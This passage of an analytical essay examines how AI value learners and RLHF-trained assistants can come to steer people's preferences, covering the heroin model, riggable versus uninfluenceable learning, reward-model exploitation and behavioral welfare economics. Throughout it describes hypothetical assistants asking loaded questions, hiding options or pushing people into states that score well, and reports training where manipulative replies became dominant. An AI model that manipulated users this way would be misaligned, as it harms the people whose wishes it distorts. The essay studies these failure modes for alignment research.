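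A correct model also doesn't stop an assistant from influencing choices. Emmons and colleagues describe someone who wants to install one of ten versions of a software package but doesn't know which are compatible with the rest of their system. The assistant knows but has no way to tell them, so it hides the incompatible versions from the list. Anyone who knows that the assistant does this learns more from the short list than from the full one. Evidence that an assistant controls what people see is therefore weak evidence that it is manipulating them.

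The assumption that preferences don't depend on the learner's actions is harder to defend than Christiano suggested. An AI system can change what people want, as it did with Bob and the conspiracy theories, and Carroll and colleagues show that existing alignment methods may then reward questionable kinds of influence. A learner could have a single, accurate model of how people's preferences change and still plan to change them. The assumption is convenient for short tasks such as delivering a parcel, but it is a poor fit for an assistant that someone talks to every day for years.

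### Separate models for forecasting and interpreting

Christiano asked in 2016 what anyone would gain by adding a good predictive model to a bad interpretive one. Taylor said that, as far as she knew, nobody had advocated such a design for learning human values. Armstrong answered that the two models are different kinds of object. In his view, a forecast of behavior is objective but useless for working out values without a further assumption, such as "everything the human does is rational" or "everything the human does is random".

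Researchers now build the two parts separately for practical reasons. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained chat assistants on simulated conversations. One language model played the user, and two others scored each finished conversation from 0 to 10. This design does not require the simulated user and the judges to reflect the same assumptions about people.

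Suh and colleagues' setup lacks the step that rewards shaping what the user wants, because the judges don't have to infer the user's goal from what the user says. The researchers extract each conversation's goal, such as rewriting a text concisely, from real conversations beforehand and show it to the judges. An assistant that talked the simulated user into wanting something easier should therefore lose points. It could still exploit the judges' own biases, so the researchers used different judges to evaluate the assistants on a benchmark.

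Simulated users can also supply the score themselves. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), the simulated user writes a private reaction to the assistant's last reply, including a rating from 1 to 5, and then writes its next message. Training on these ratings produced competitive assistants with less than half the computation that external judges required. The same network forecasts the user's messages and interprets what the user thinks, but it learned the messages from real chat logs and the private reactions from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read the logs and inferred what each user thought. The rating depends on the whole conversation so far, including anything the assistant did to put the user in a generous mood.

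This is closer to the learner in Taylor's reconstruction, but still quite different. The ratings measure satisfaction with a reply, and the assistant doesn't use them to build a lasting picture of what the user values. Separate models are common in 2026, but it is much rarer for one of them to infer a person's preferences from behavior that the assistant has shaped.

The Minecraft assistant of Laidlaw and colleagues is closer to what Christiano had in mind. One network predicts both the human's next action and the house the human is trying to build. It learns both from the same simulated games, in which the house is fixed before play begins, so the two predictions should agree more closely as training goes on. They needn't agree exactly, since the part that predicts the house tended to overfit to recently seen houses, and Laidlaw and colleagues added a penalty to restrain it. But the reward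 in training depends on the real house, so a plan that relied on such errors would reduce the assistant's reward.

### One model that explains everything

Armstrong rejected the two-model reconstruction and responded with the heroin model, whose learner has only one model and never contradicts itself. In *Heroin model*, the learner initially assigns a value of at most −1.15 to forcing the drug on someone and at least 1.15 to leaving them alone. Once accurate forecasts of how people react rule out every explanation except a conditional preference, the learner values forcing the drug on them more than leaving them alone.

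Conservation of expected evidence doesn't prevent this. The learner finishes learning before it acts, so it isn't trying to change its own mind. It forces heroin on people because it already believes they like the drug when they are forced to take it. Armstrong gave a simpler case in the earlier exchange. If someone holds a gun to a person's head and orders them to say they are perfectly happy, a learner that assumes rationality will conclude that the person enjoys being threatened.

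The evenings assistant could reach the same kind of conclusion. Suppose it knows that a particular person would answer E to the loaded question and H to the neutral one, and its model treats calm answers as accurate. Both answers are accurate if the person wants shows after being reminded of their long week and wants piano lessons otherwise. Shows are worth 10 in the first case and lessons are worth 1 in the second, so the assistant gives the reminder.

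Taylor objected in the comments on *Heroin model* that behavior can't support this comparison. People's choices within a situation show how the options there compare with each other, but not whether they would rather be in a different situation. For example, subtracting 20 points from everything that happens after the reminder makes shows worth −10 instead of 10, and lessons −20 instead of 0. The gap between them is still 10, so the person makes the same choice and every forecast stays the same, but the assistant will now avoid giving the reminder.

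She suggested looking at whether people try to bring about the situation. Someone who closes the app whenever the assistant mentions their week gives it evidence that they dislike the reminder. If people neither seek nor avoid the situation, the natural conclusion is that both branches are about equally good, so the learner has no reason to prefer either. This works only where people have some control over what the assistant does to them.

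Armstrong said he had treated the strength of people's reactions as a sign of how much reward was at stake, so he counted a desperate search for heroin as evidence of a high reward on that branch. Taylor asked why it wasn't evidence that going without heroin had become terrible, and Armstrong conceded that this was a good point. Another reader imagined a drug that does nothing except cure its own withdrawal symptoms. The first dose benefits nobody, but it gives anyone who takes it a good reason to want a second.

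Taylor and Armstrong did not settle the matter. Taylor also disputed that heroin makes preferences easier to satisfy, since addicts might demand twice as much as the AI can supply. Armstrong replied that heroin was only the first step. The AI could then offer more of it to anyone who said that their true reward function was *r*, and a model that treats people as rational would have to treat that statement as true. Taylor predicted that a precise version of this argument would have the same problem with constants.

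Given her objection, the heroin model establishes only that a coherent learner can end up behaving as if it were manipulating people, and that more accurate forecasts can cause this. Whether it does so depends on the rule for comparing rewards across situations, and a different rule reverses the result. A designer still has to choose a rule and can't check it against people's choices within each situation.

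Ordinary reward models have the same gap. Laidlaw and colleagues note that RLHF compares conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, adding a constant to the score of every possible reply in one conversation doesn't change the predicted choices, so the comparisons can't determine whether one conversation is better than another. This is harmless when the system only picks the next reply. But when developers train it over many turns, its earlier messages affect which conversation it ends up in, and the reward model will score those conversations differently in ways that annotators' choices don't constrain.

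### Training by trial and error

Christiano's argument is about what a learner expects, but training can change a system regardless of what the system expects. In reinforcement learning, the system tries out variations and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose developers train the evenings assistant this way, using *Q* to calculate each score after a person has answered. Over many runs, each plan's average score will match the score it had with separate models, because real people now give the answers that *P* had to forecast. Training will favor the loaded question even if the assistant's beliefs imply a score of 5.445 for both ways of asking.

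The system must produce loaded wording by chance often enough for training to reinforce it, but this requirement seems easy to meet. Williams and colleagues began with a safety-trained model that behaved well almost everywhere and relied on random sampling to find better-scoring replies. Manipulative replies became dominant within a few rounds. They attribute this to imperfect feedback rather than their particular algorithm, and expect methods that explore better to make manipulation more effective.

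The other requirement is that the score comes from an interpretation of what people do. The Minecraft assistant doesn't meet this requirement. Its training score depends on the house that the simulated human actually has in mind, so provoking a misleading move does not raise the score. Researchers can score an assistant this way in a simulation because they chose the goal themselves. With real users, they have to estimate the goal. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) describes how optimization in language model training can systematically favor responses that the estimated preference model overvalues, which amplifies the model's errors instead of averaging them out.

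Of the ways the failure could return, this one requires the fewest assumptions. It needs no separate predictor, unusual theory of preference or belief about influence, and it matches how developers train current systems, except that those systems have no trusted situation. Standard RLHF gives every comparison the same weight, so training can reward a system for shaping people without rewarding it for first moving them into a particular situation. If developers gave more weight to feedback from calm or deliberate users, as some researchers propose, training would also begin to reward systems for moving people into those states.

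### Better forecasts with the same interpretation

Taylor asked Armstrong whether he was worried that her learner's bad predictions would eventually lead it to replace its model. He didn't address this directly, but the worry is serious. The evenings assistant with one model forecasts that half of calm people will answer E. In its logs, 30% will answer E after neutral questions and 90% after loaded ones. Any competent team would notice the errors and train a new predictor on the logs. If they left the interpretation unchanged, the more accurate forecasts alone would turn a learner that finds no gain in framing into one that scores it at 9.01.

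They could also try to update the interpretation, but the logs fit at least two repairs. Perhaps answers to loaded questions don't reflect what people want, or perhaps what people want depends on how someone asks them, as in the heroin model. Both repairs predict 90%, but under the first the loaded question is worthless as evidence, while under the second asking it can be the best plan available. More data won't show which repair is right, because the designer has to supply the link between preferences and behavior. Everitt and colleagues point out that the usual choice, Boltzmann rationality, does not describe data that the agent has tampered with.

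Steinhardt and Evans found the same imbalance in cases that involve no manipulation. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could do better, but a small error in how it links the task to the goal might push its accuracy below 99%. Developers who choose between the two by predictive accuracy may well pick the one that is wrong about what the person cares about.

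Steinhardt and Evans also simulated someone who had nine days to finish a tedious piece of work and left it until the last day. After six days, a model that allowed only for random errors assigned a very high probability to the person not caring about the work. When the person finished it, the model attributed the person's behavior to noise and returned to roughly its original estimate. A model that allowed for procrastination never assigned a high probability to the person not caring. The results differed because they had built into the second model the possibility that people overweight the present.

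Current work on simulated users also separates the model of the user from the judges that score the assistant. Suh and colleagues varied the simulated user while keeping the judges and scoring rubric constant, which is the right way to compare simulators. Training with a language model that was only instructed to act like a user raised the assistant's scores, but real people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. Training with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages raised this to 58%. Better prediction made the training carry over to real people, and the same should hold for any shaping of users that the training rewards. Neither this system nor the one built by Naous and colleagues has a fixed rule about which situations to treat as reliable, so neither would have an incentive to steer people into such situations.

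*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) identifies mild conditions on human behavior under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model. Under those conditions, a designer who keeps improving the human model will keep getting closer to what people want. But the size of the model's error depends on which situations the learner puts people in. In the evenings example, *Q* is almost exactly right about neutral questions and badly wrong about loaded ones, and a learner with accurate forecasts will ask the loaded ones.

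## Does a proof that learning cannot be rigged rule this out?

A designer could try to change the learning step so that nothing the learner does can push its conclusions towards a convenient answer. Armstrong and colleagues (2020) define two properties a learning process would need for this, and prove how they are related. The mathematics is sound, and the properties rule out some of the behavior described so far. But a designer can satisfy both with a learning rule under which the evenings assistant still asks its loaded question.

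### A child asks about a career

A child will decide whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent. Success is worth 10 if the child's goal is banking but only 1 if it is medicine, so the child does better if the parent says "banker". The child's learning process is the rule "adopt whatever goal the parent names". Armstrong and colleagues define a learning process broadly, as any rule that assigns probabilities to reward functions given a complete history. Whether the child can exploit the rule depends on its prior, meaning what it expects each parent to say.

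| What the child expects | What choosing a parent changes | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same fact | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | Possibly the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | The career | Riggable |

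A process is riggable if the learner's own actions change the reward function it can expect to end up with. It is unriggable if this average is the same for every policy π, from any point in the interaction onwards:

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi) \sum_{r} P(r \mid h)\; r$$

Here *h* is a complete history and *r* is a reward function. The expression is a weighted average of whole reward functions. Requiring it to stay constant amounts to conservation of expected evidence.

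Uninfluenceable is a stronger condition. The conclusion must depend only on the environment, written μ, so that acting can reveal the right reward function but never alter it:

$$P(r \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(r \mid \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h)$$

An early post on the idea, *uninfluenceable agents*, describes such a process as one whose outcome depends only on an outside fact the agent cannot control.

The child with independent parents fails this stronger test. Suppose the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the child asks the mother, it becomes certain that banking is the right goal, and if it asks the father, it becomes certain that medicine is. No fact settled in advance could make both conclusions correct.

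That failure matters because an agent can still reverse the goals it gets from an unriggable process. In another of the paper's examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, it has a 50% chance of wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps the goals because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

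### What the theorems establish

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the learner averages over facts its actions can't change. The converse holds in a weaker form. If the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart that gives the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same best behavior.

The counterpart can be strange. For the child with independent parents, Armstrong and colleagues construct one in which the true goal is one and a half times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward if both parents would say "banker", and an even mix of the two rewards if they would disagree. A child who hears "banker" from its mother can't tell these two worlds apart, and the average of the two goals is exactly the banker reward. But nobody would have proposed those goals as an account of what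 the child should want.

The counterpart keeps the same best behavior, even when that behavior is bad. The chess agent has an uninfluenceable counterpart that also swaps its goals and then loses on purpose. This counterpart needs a prior that includes worlds where the coin's result depends on whether the agent swapped its goals. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that introduces the paper, says that the larger set of environments may have to include "impossible" ones. A designer who wants the stronger property to exclude the chess trick therefore has to decide which environments and goals are reasonable before applying the theorem.

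A learner gives up reward with certainty if it follows one policy when another was sure to score higher on every reward function it might adopt. This never happens with an unriggable process, but it happens with any riggable process under some relabelling, which means substituting different reward functions for the ones being learned about while leaving the process's structure alone. A small change to the career example shows how. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child one point whatever the child's goal is, and that she will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 beats the 1 it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the father would have scored one point higher on both the banker and the doctor reward functions.

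### The same choices on a grid

Armstrong and colleagues then trained simulated robots by trial and error on a grid of 12 squares. From the starting square, money lies one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 under the banker goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor goal, and every move subtracts 0.1. A robot that asks nobody keeps an even mix of the two goals.

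The standard robot adopts the first answer it receives. A second robot, which the paper calls counterfactual, pursues whatever goal the mother would have named if it had gone straight to her. The researchers stipulated that her answer is correct.

| Parents' answers | What the standard robot does | Its own score | True value | Value for the counterfactual robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
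| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent, equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the top row, both robots can predict what the mother will say. The counterfactual robot acts on the prediction and takes the money in one move. The standard robot's rule counts only answers the robot has received, so the robot makes a five-move trip to get one.

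When both parents would say "doctor", the standard robot avoids them. Avoiding them is worth 4.9 to it (half of 10, minus 0.1 for one move), while an answer would leave it with a goal worth at most 1. The evenings assistant did the same thing when it had no way to frame its question, keeping people hurried so that nobody could give an answer that counted.

With independent parents, the standard robot asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2, which would be right if his answer settled the matter. By the mother's standard, it gets an average of 5.2 when the parents agree and −0.3 when they don't, for an overall average of 2.45. If the parents are certain to agree, and "banker" and "doctor" are equally likely, the two robots behave identically and both expect 5.2.

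### Learning from what people would have said

The counterfactual robot is an instance of a general construction that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain the construction with an envelope. An agent told to maximize the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago can't influence its goal. If it is told to maximize whatever reward function the envelope will contain an hour from now, it can write its own. If it is told to maximize the one the envelope would have contained in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, it can still write a note, but the note doesn't change what would otherwise have been there.

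The construction takes the original rule, even a riggable one, and applies it to the histories that would have occurred if the agent had followed some fixed default policy π₀:

$$P(r \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\, P(r \mid h)$$

Everitt and colleagues see a practical advantage here, because the designer no longer has to specify how people's words relate to a hidden preference. The agent instead has to estimate what a person would have said under the default policy. This is an ordinary causal question, and the agent can learn to estimate the answer if the same causes operate in both cases.

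Everitt and colleagues point out that the construction may also lead the agent to ignore a real correction that people would not have made under the default policy. For example, it might ignore a correction from someone who discovered a fault only because the agent caused it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the broader problem that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. An uninfluenceable process must therefore be right from the start. As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues propose an agent that plans as if its current learning process will stay in place. This agent would have no reason to resist if its users replaced that process.

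### A rule that connects facts to preferences

Both properties describe how a conclusion depends on the environment, but not whether the conclusion is about what people want. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI needs to find out whether humans prefer cake or death, and it can ask two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If it asks a guard at random and believes the answer, the process counts as proper learning, even though half the time it will learn the opposite of what humans want. The answer "cake" shows that either this guard is honest and humans prefer cake, or he is a liar and they prefer death.

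The more sensible procedure is to work out which guard is honest and then believe him, but this procedure is riggable. If death is easier to provide than cake and the honest guard is likely to say "cake", the AI gains by never becoming certain which guard is honest. A powerful AI might instead take control of the honest guard before asking him. A value learner that trusts calm answers follows the same procedure, with a calm person in place of the honest guard.

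Assistance games don't seem to escape this. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah pointed out, in an exchange about the ideas in *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, that each game contains a true reward function by construction. The paper replies that an AI still needs bridging assumptions to get from what it observes to what people prefer. In an assistance game, the rationality model supplies them. The theorems take this model as given, and behavior alone can't confirm it.

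### Three rules for the evenings assistant

The evenings assistant example shows how much depends on the rule. Suppose the assistant accurately forecasts that 30% of calm people will ask for entertainment (E) rather than piano lessons (H) after a neutral question, and 90% after a loaded one. For simplicity, assume an answer settles the matter completely, as a parent's answer does for the child. Serving the recorded preference is still worth 10 if it is E and 1 if it is H.

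The rule that **the preference is what the person says when calm** is riggable, because the assistant's choice of wording moves the expected share of E from 30% to 90%. A neutral question scores 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1 = 3.7 and a loaded one scores 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so the assistant asks the loaded one.

That verdict depends on the assistant's prior. If the assistant believed that everyone gives the same answer to both questions, it would be like the child whose parents always agree, and the same rule would be uninfluenceable. Like the learner with one model, it would then see no advantage in loaded wording but might use it anyway. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* suspected that such a prior could have unsafe consequences in a world where people's answers are plainly open to influence, but couldn't find a clear toy example. The evenings assistant is one, because its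 process passes the test due to a wrong prior and becomes riggable when the prior is corrected.

**The preference is what the person would have said when calm under a default policy.** The counterfactual construction makes this preference uninfluenceable whatever the default is. If the default is to leave people alone for ten minutes and then ask neutrally, the assistant does well. Asking neutrally is worth 3.7, while asking the loaded question and then serving shows to everyone is worth only 3.0, because the response gives the assistant no information about the neutral answer.

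But suppose the designer takes the default from the product's existing script, which uses the loaded question. The assistant will then ask that question too, since this is the surest way to find out how people would have answered it. Or suppose the default is to leave the assistant switched off. If nobody would then have calmed people down or asked them anything, the rule leaves the probabilities at 50:50 forever, and the assistant serves shows to everyone, even someone who calmly asks for piano lessons.

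**The preference is what the person was disposed to say before the assistant acted.** The assistant cannot alter a past disposition, but each person had a separate disposition for each question. If the answers to the two questions are independent, 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 66% of people were disposed to answer them differently, and for them the rule is incomplete until the designer chooses a question.

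The designer might try to avoid choosing by recording the whole pattern, so that someone "wants shows if reminded of a hard week and lessons otherwise". This approach is just as uninfluenceable, but the assistant then gives the reminder because that branch is worth more, as in the heroin model.

| Rule for the preference | Riggable? | Best plan for the assistant | Its score | True value to the person |
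|---|---|---|---|---|
| What they say when calm | Yes | Ask the loaded question | 9.1 | 2.73 |
| What they would have said, default neutral | No | Ask neutrally | 3.7 | 3.63 |
| What they would have said, default loaded | No | Ask the loaded question | 9.1 | 2.73 |
| What they would have said, assistant off | No | Serve shows to everyone | 5.0 | 2.96 |
| Earlier disposition, neutral question | No | Ask neutrally | 3.7 | 3.63 |
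| Earlier disposition, whichever question it asks | No | Ask the loaded question | 9.1 | 2.73 |

The true values are based on the same assumptions as before, including that neutral calm answers are 99% accurate. Five of the six rules pass the strongest test in the 2020 paper. Two of those five produce the same plan and the same score as the riggable rule.

Referring to a person's "calm" answer involves a similar hidden choice. A person who is hurried when the assistant first meets them has no calm answer yet, only the answers they would give after being calmed in different ways. Ten minutes alone and ten minutes of friendly talk about a hard week may both calm them but lead to different answers. Deciding which answer reveals their preference requires a normative assumption, and so does choosing the neutral question as the default. Most people would agree on both choices in this example, but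 they would have more trouble with a product that has no obvious neutral state, such as a companion app.

Changing preferences make the choice of a reference point harder still. Carroll and colleagues examine a system that evaluates outcomes by a person's initial preferences, and another that uses the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. Both objectives can reward influencing the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. Left alone, he would keep the ambition but never pursue it. A system that serves this ambition urges him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he comes to hate the life. The system changes him because satisfying his original ambition requires it, without ever rigging what it learns about that ambition.

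### An unriggable reward for smiles

The commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* had a more basic objection. A learning process could be certain, whatever happens, that the right reward function measures how much the AI's human teacher smiles. No action can change that conclusion, so the process is unriggable, but the AI still has a strong incentive to make the teacher smile, for example by injecting a drug. The commenter concluded that the mathematical property doesn't guarantee what the word "uninfluenceability" implies, and suggested adding constraints that separate the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

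Even if smiles are a bad goal, which no theorem about learning can fairly be expected to repair, the smile example generalizes, and this makes the theorems less reassuring as a protection against steering. For any learning process, Armstrong and colleagues define a single combined reward function that scores each history by the average reward under the conclusions the process would draw from that history. A learner that pursued this function from the start would have nothing left to learn, so its learning would be trivially uninfluenceable, but it would rank every plan exactly as the original learner did.

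For the evenings assistant under the riggable rule, the combined function is roughly "serve calm people what they asked for, with 10 points for shows and 1 for lessons". An assistant with this fixed goal asks the loaded question and scores 9.1. So for every riggable learner there is an uninfluenceable one that behaves the same way, and a proof of uninfluenceability can't by itself exclude any behavior. The paper notes that nobody can tell from the combined function whether the process behind it was riggable, and it limits its claims to whether a learning process is bad, not whether the resulting behavior is.

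The theorems are still useful to a designer who has already identified a fact worth learning, such as the answer to a neutral question, and wants to ensure the learner tracks it. They remove one reason for the learner to shape people's answers, namely to push an open question towards a convenient conclusion. But a rule that counts the shaped answer as the preference gives the learner a different reason, which the theorems don't remove.

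### Guarantees that hold preferences fixed

Recent results on assistance games avoid rigging mostly by assuming that the learner can't affect what people want. In the games that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, the human's goal is drawn at random before play begins, and the robot can't change it. They are concerned with robots that people can't correct. In one example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes out of blocks, and the robot interprets each of the human's moves as if the human were working alone. If the robot starts out only 30% sure of the right shape, the human's most informative move raises this to at most 46%, however rational the robot assumes the human to be, and the robot builds the wrong shape.

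The alternative is a robot that assumes people choose moves partly to inform it. In a certain class of games, a person can then convey any goal with a single move, whatever the robot believed beforehand. This gives people more control over the robot, but the result doesn't cover a robot that can influence which goal they have.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give guarantees for preferences that change from round to round but not for ones that respond to play, and they prove that something like this restriction is necessary. They measure regret, the gap between the reward that the human and assistant earn and what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned in hindsight. A good learning algorithm makes the average regret per round shrink towards zero, but no algorithm can guarantee this if an adversary can choose each preference after seeing the earlier rounds. With three possible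 preferences and two signals the human can send, the adversary can hold the human and assistant to a success rate of one half. The best fixed strategies would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time, so the average regret stays at least one sixth per round however long they play.

Real people aren't adversaries trying to confuse their assistants, so the proof doesn't predict failure in ordinary use. Its measure of performance, regret, is a bigger concern because it can miss steering. Regret compares the pair's reward with the best possible reward for the preferences that actually occurred. If an assistant nudged someone towards preferences that are easy to satisfy, both rewards would be high and the regret low, so the steering would count as good assistance.

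Allowing people to learn relaxes the assumption only partly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives guarantees for inferring the reward function of someone who is still learning to act well. The person's reward function stays fixed while they learn, and the system inferring it only observes them. The guarantees also assume that either the person's average regret per round approaches zero or their behavior converges to the Boltzmann model's.

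*Constructive Alignment* (2026) drops the assumption that preferences are fixed. It treats people's preferences and beliefs as things the system shapes, and has the system improve their estimated well-being within limits called meta-preferences. These limits cover how far the system may shift what people want or believe, and whether it may set their short-term wants against their longer-term values. They could rule out the evenings assistant's loaded question, however well it scores. But someone still has to decide how much shifting is too much, and a system that infers the limits from what people say about them could shape those answers too.

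## Can calm, informed and deliberate choices be shaped?

Like the designer of a value learner, economists who judge whether a policy leaves people better off must decide which choices to trust. They have traditionally assumed that whatever a person chooses is best for that person. This assumption fails when the same person chooses differently after a change in the wording or the default option. Behavioral welfare economists try to judge welfare from such inconsistent choices, and one of their procedures amounts to listing the situations in which choices are trusted.

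### Deleting suspect choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) separate the options a person faces from what they call ancillary conditions. These are features of the setting, such as which option is the default, that may change the choice but don't matter to someone choosing on the person's behalf. Roughly, they count *x* as better than *y* if the person never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

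This criterion never overrules a choice, but it often gives no answer. Someone who asks for piano lessons after a neutral question and for shows after a loaded one has no unambiguous preference between them. An analyst who wants an answer has to shrink the welfare-relevant domain, the set of choice situations that count as evidence. Lessons then rank above shows if the analyst drops the loaded question, and below them if the analyst drops the neutral one.

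Bernheim and Rangel's main reason for deleting a situation is that the person misperceived the options because of a failure of attention, memory, forecasting or learning. They look for evidence of this outside the choices. Suppose someone picks one option after hearing both described, and the other when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, the person probably couldn't read the written part, so the first choice is the better guide to what they want. Similarly, American visitors to Britain often look only to the left before stepping into the road, which people attribute to a mistake about the traffic rather than a wish to be hit. Where hard evidence is lacking but reasonable people agree that conditions were bad, Bernheim and Rangel would label the situation provisionally suspect and let critics check how the conclusions change if it is included.

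A learner with a fixed list of trusted situations also discards evidence, but it has no such safeguard and may never discover that there is a conflict to resolve. The economist compares choices across situations, whereas the evenings assistant might ask only the loaded question and never learn how the person would have answered the neutral one.

The misperception test would catch outright lies, such as the chatbot's false report that a booking had gone through. It handles the loaded question less well, because the person knows what both options are. Bernheim and Rangel mention removing situations that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker", but the criterion they develop in detail suits confusion much better than manipulation.

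They also consider keeping only choices that fit together and ignoring isolated anomalies. But they concede that all behavior is coherent if the analyst looks at a narrow enough slice of it. For example, an assistant that asks the same loaded question every evening will get consistent answers.

Asking people to decide which of their own choices should count does not settle the matter. Bernheim and Rangel test this approach on someone who prefers one option the day before and the other when the moment comes. Some people would trust the earlier choice because it was made at a distance from temptation, while others would trust the later one because people only appreciate a reward properly when it is in front of them. If the person decides in advance which one to trust, that decision is also made at a distance, and any challenge to it needs a further choice to settle it. A value learner can also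 word the question "Which of your answers should I rely on?" to suit itself.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that their criterion comes close to the standard one when inconsistencies are small, but it may rank very few options when choices conflict severely. If a capable persuader could get a calm, informed person to choose either of two options, neither would be unambiguously better, and we could rank them only by deciding which influences to exclude.

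### Is there a rational self to consult?

Many behavioral economists take a more ambitious approach, treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that this presupposes a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. They object that psychology describes the shell, but nobody explains how the inner agent thinks or why it would have settled preferences about everything.

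An experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler illustrates the problem. Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others received the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it back. Both groups could go home with the same things, but the median valuation was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. People may feel the loss of a mug more strongly than the gain of one. That would explain the difference, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

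A value learner that needs a single value for the mug has to choose between the choosers' valuation and the sellers'. At a price of $5, the typical chooser, who hasn't been given the mug, takes the money, while the typical seller, who has, keeps the mug. If the learner's model treats both situations as reliable, the learner can influence which preference it records by deciding whether to give a student the mug before asking, even if the student is calm and well informed about mugs.

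Bernheim and Rangel try to avoid the inner agent by defining welfare through choices alone, without reference to any underlying objective. On their approach, someone who chose as both groups of students did would have no clear ranking of the mug and $5. A value learner can't avoid the inner agent so easily, because it assumes that a reward function underlies the behavior. The criticism by Infante and colleagues therefore applies more directly to the value learner.

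On a related view, people partly construct their preferences as they choose. In a cafeteria example from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, customers tend to choose whatever the director displays most prominently. Thaler and Sunstein write that these customers "lack well-formed preferences" before the director arranges the food, and conclude that the director should choose the arrangement that is best for customers. Infante and colleagues, who discuss the example, doubt that the director can then also claim to follow the customers' own judgment.

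If preferences are constructed in this way, the evenings example oversimplifies the harm of framing. It assumes that everyone already has a preference, which the answer to a framed question can misrepresent. Someone with no settled view about piano lessons may have no preference for the assistant to get wrong. The objection to the loaded question would then have to be that the assistant settled the matter in its own favor.

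Constructed preferences are unlikely to explain every choice. Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, as when households fail to find the cheapest of several complicated tariffs for identical energy. The tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and it is safe to assume people would rather pay less. The usual markers of good judgment are most useful for choices like this, where an analyst can check the answer independently.

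### Informed choices

Financial decisions allow such a check. In *Evaluating Deliberative Competence*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Lusardi (2021) asked people to value the same future payment, in immediate dollars, under two descriptions. The simple one might promise $20 in 72 days. The complex one would offer the proceeds of $10 invested for 72 days at 1% a day, compounded daily, which is about the same amount. Nobody told participants that the offers came in matching pairs. Someone who understands compound interest should value both equally, so the gap between the two valuations measures how badly a person misunderstood the complex description.

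Before the valuations, some participants watched a video lesson on compound interest, with a script taken from a popular investment guide. The lesson combined useful material, such as a shortcut for calculating how long money takes to double, with stories of small sums that grew into fortunes and a remark attributed to Einstein about the power of compounding. A control group watched a video on a different financial topic. A third group saw the lesson without the rhetoric, and a fourth saw the rhetoric and a basic explanation of compounding, but not the shortcut. In a second experiment, the lesson included practice problems with individual feedback.

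| Group | Test score out of 5 | Value placed on a future dollar, complex description | Average gap between descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: control | 1.96 | 59 cents | 24.4 cents |
| Full lesson | 3.41 | 73 cents | 22.9 cents |
| Substance only | 3.23 | 63 cents | 22.0 cents |
| Rhetoric only | 2.46 | 78 cents | 19.8 cents |
| Second experiment: control | 1.85 | 60 cents | 25.7 cents |
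| Lesson with practice and feedback | 3.45 | 75 cents | 18.6 cents |

The full lesson succeeded by the usual standards. Test scores rose sharply, and people who tend to underestimate compound growth placed a higher value on investments that compound. But the gap barely changed because the lesson raised valuations generally, which helped people who had valued these investments too little and harmed those who had valued them correctly or too highly.

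The cut-down lesson with only the substance raised test scores almost as much as the full lesson did, but had no statistically detectable effect on valuations. The one with only the rhetoric had a much smaller effect on test scores but moved valuations at least as much as the full lesson. People who watched the full lesson could therefore have passed a test because of the substance and changed their choices because of the rhetoric.

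An assistant that trusts anyone who passes a comprehension test could therefore teach the material properly and add rhetoric favoring the choice that suits the assistant. The preselected forms had a similar effect on the cancer patients, but the compounding experiment also separated the part of a lesson that produces understanding from the part that produces the choice.

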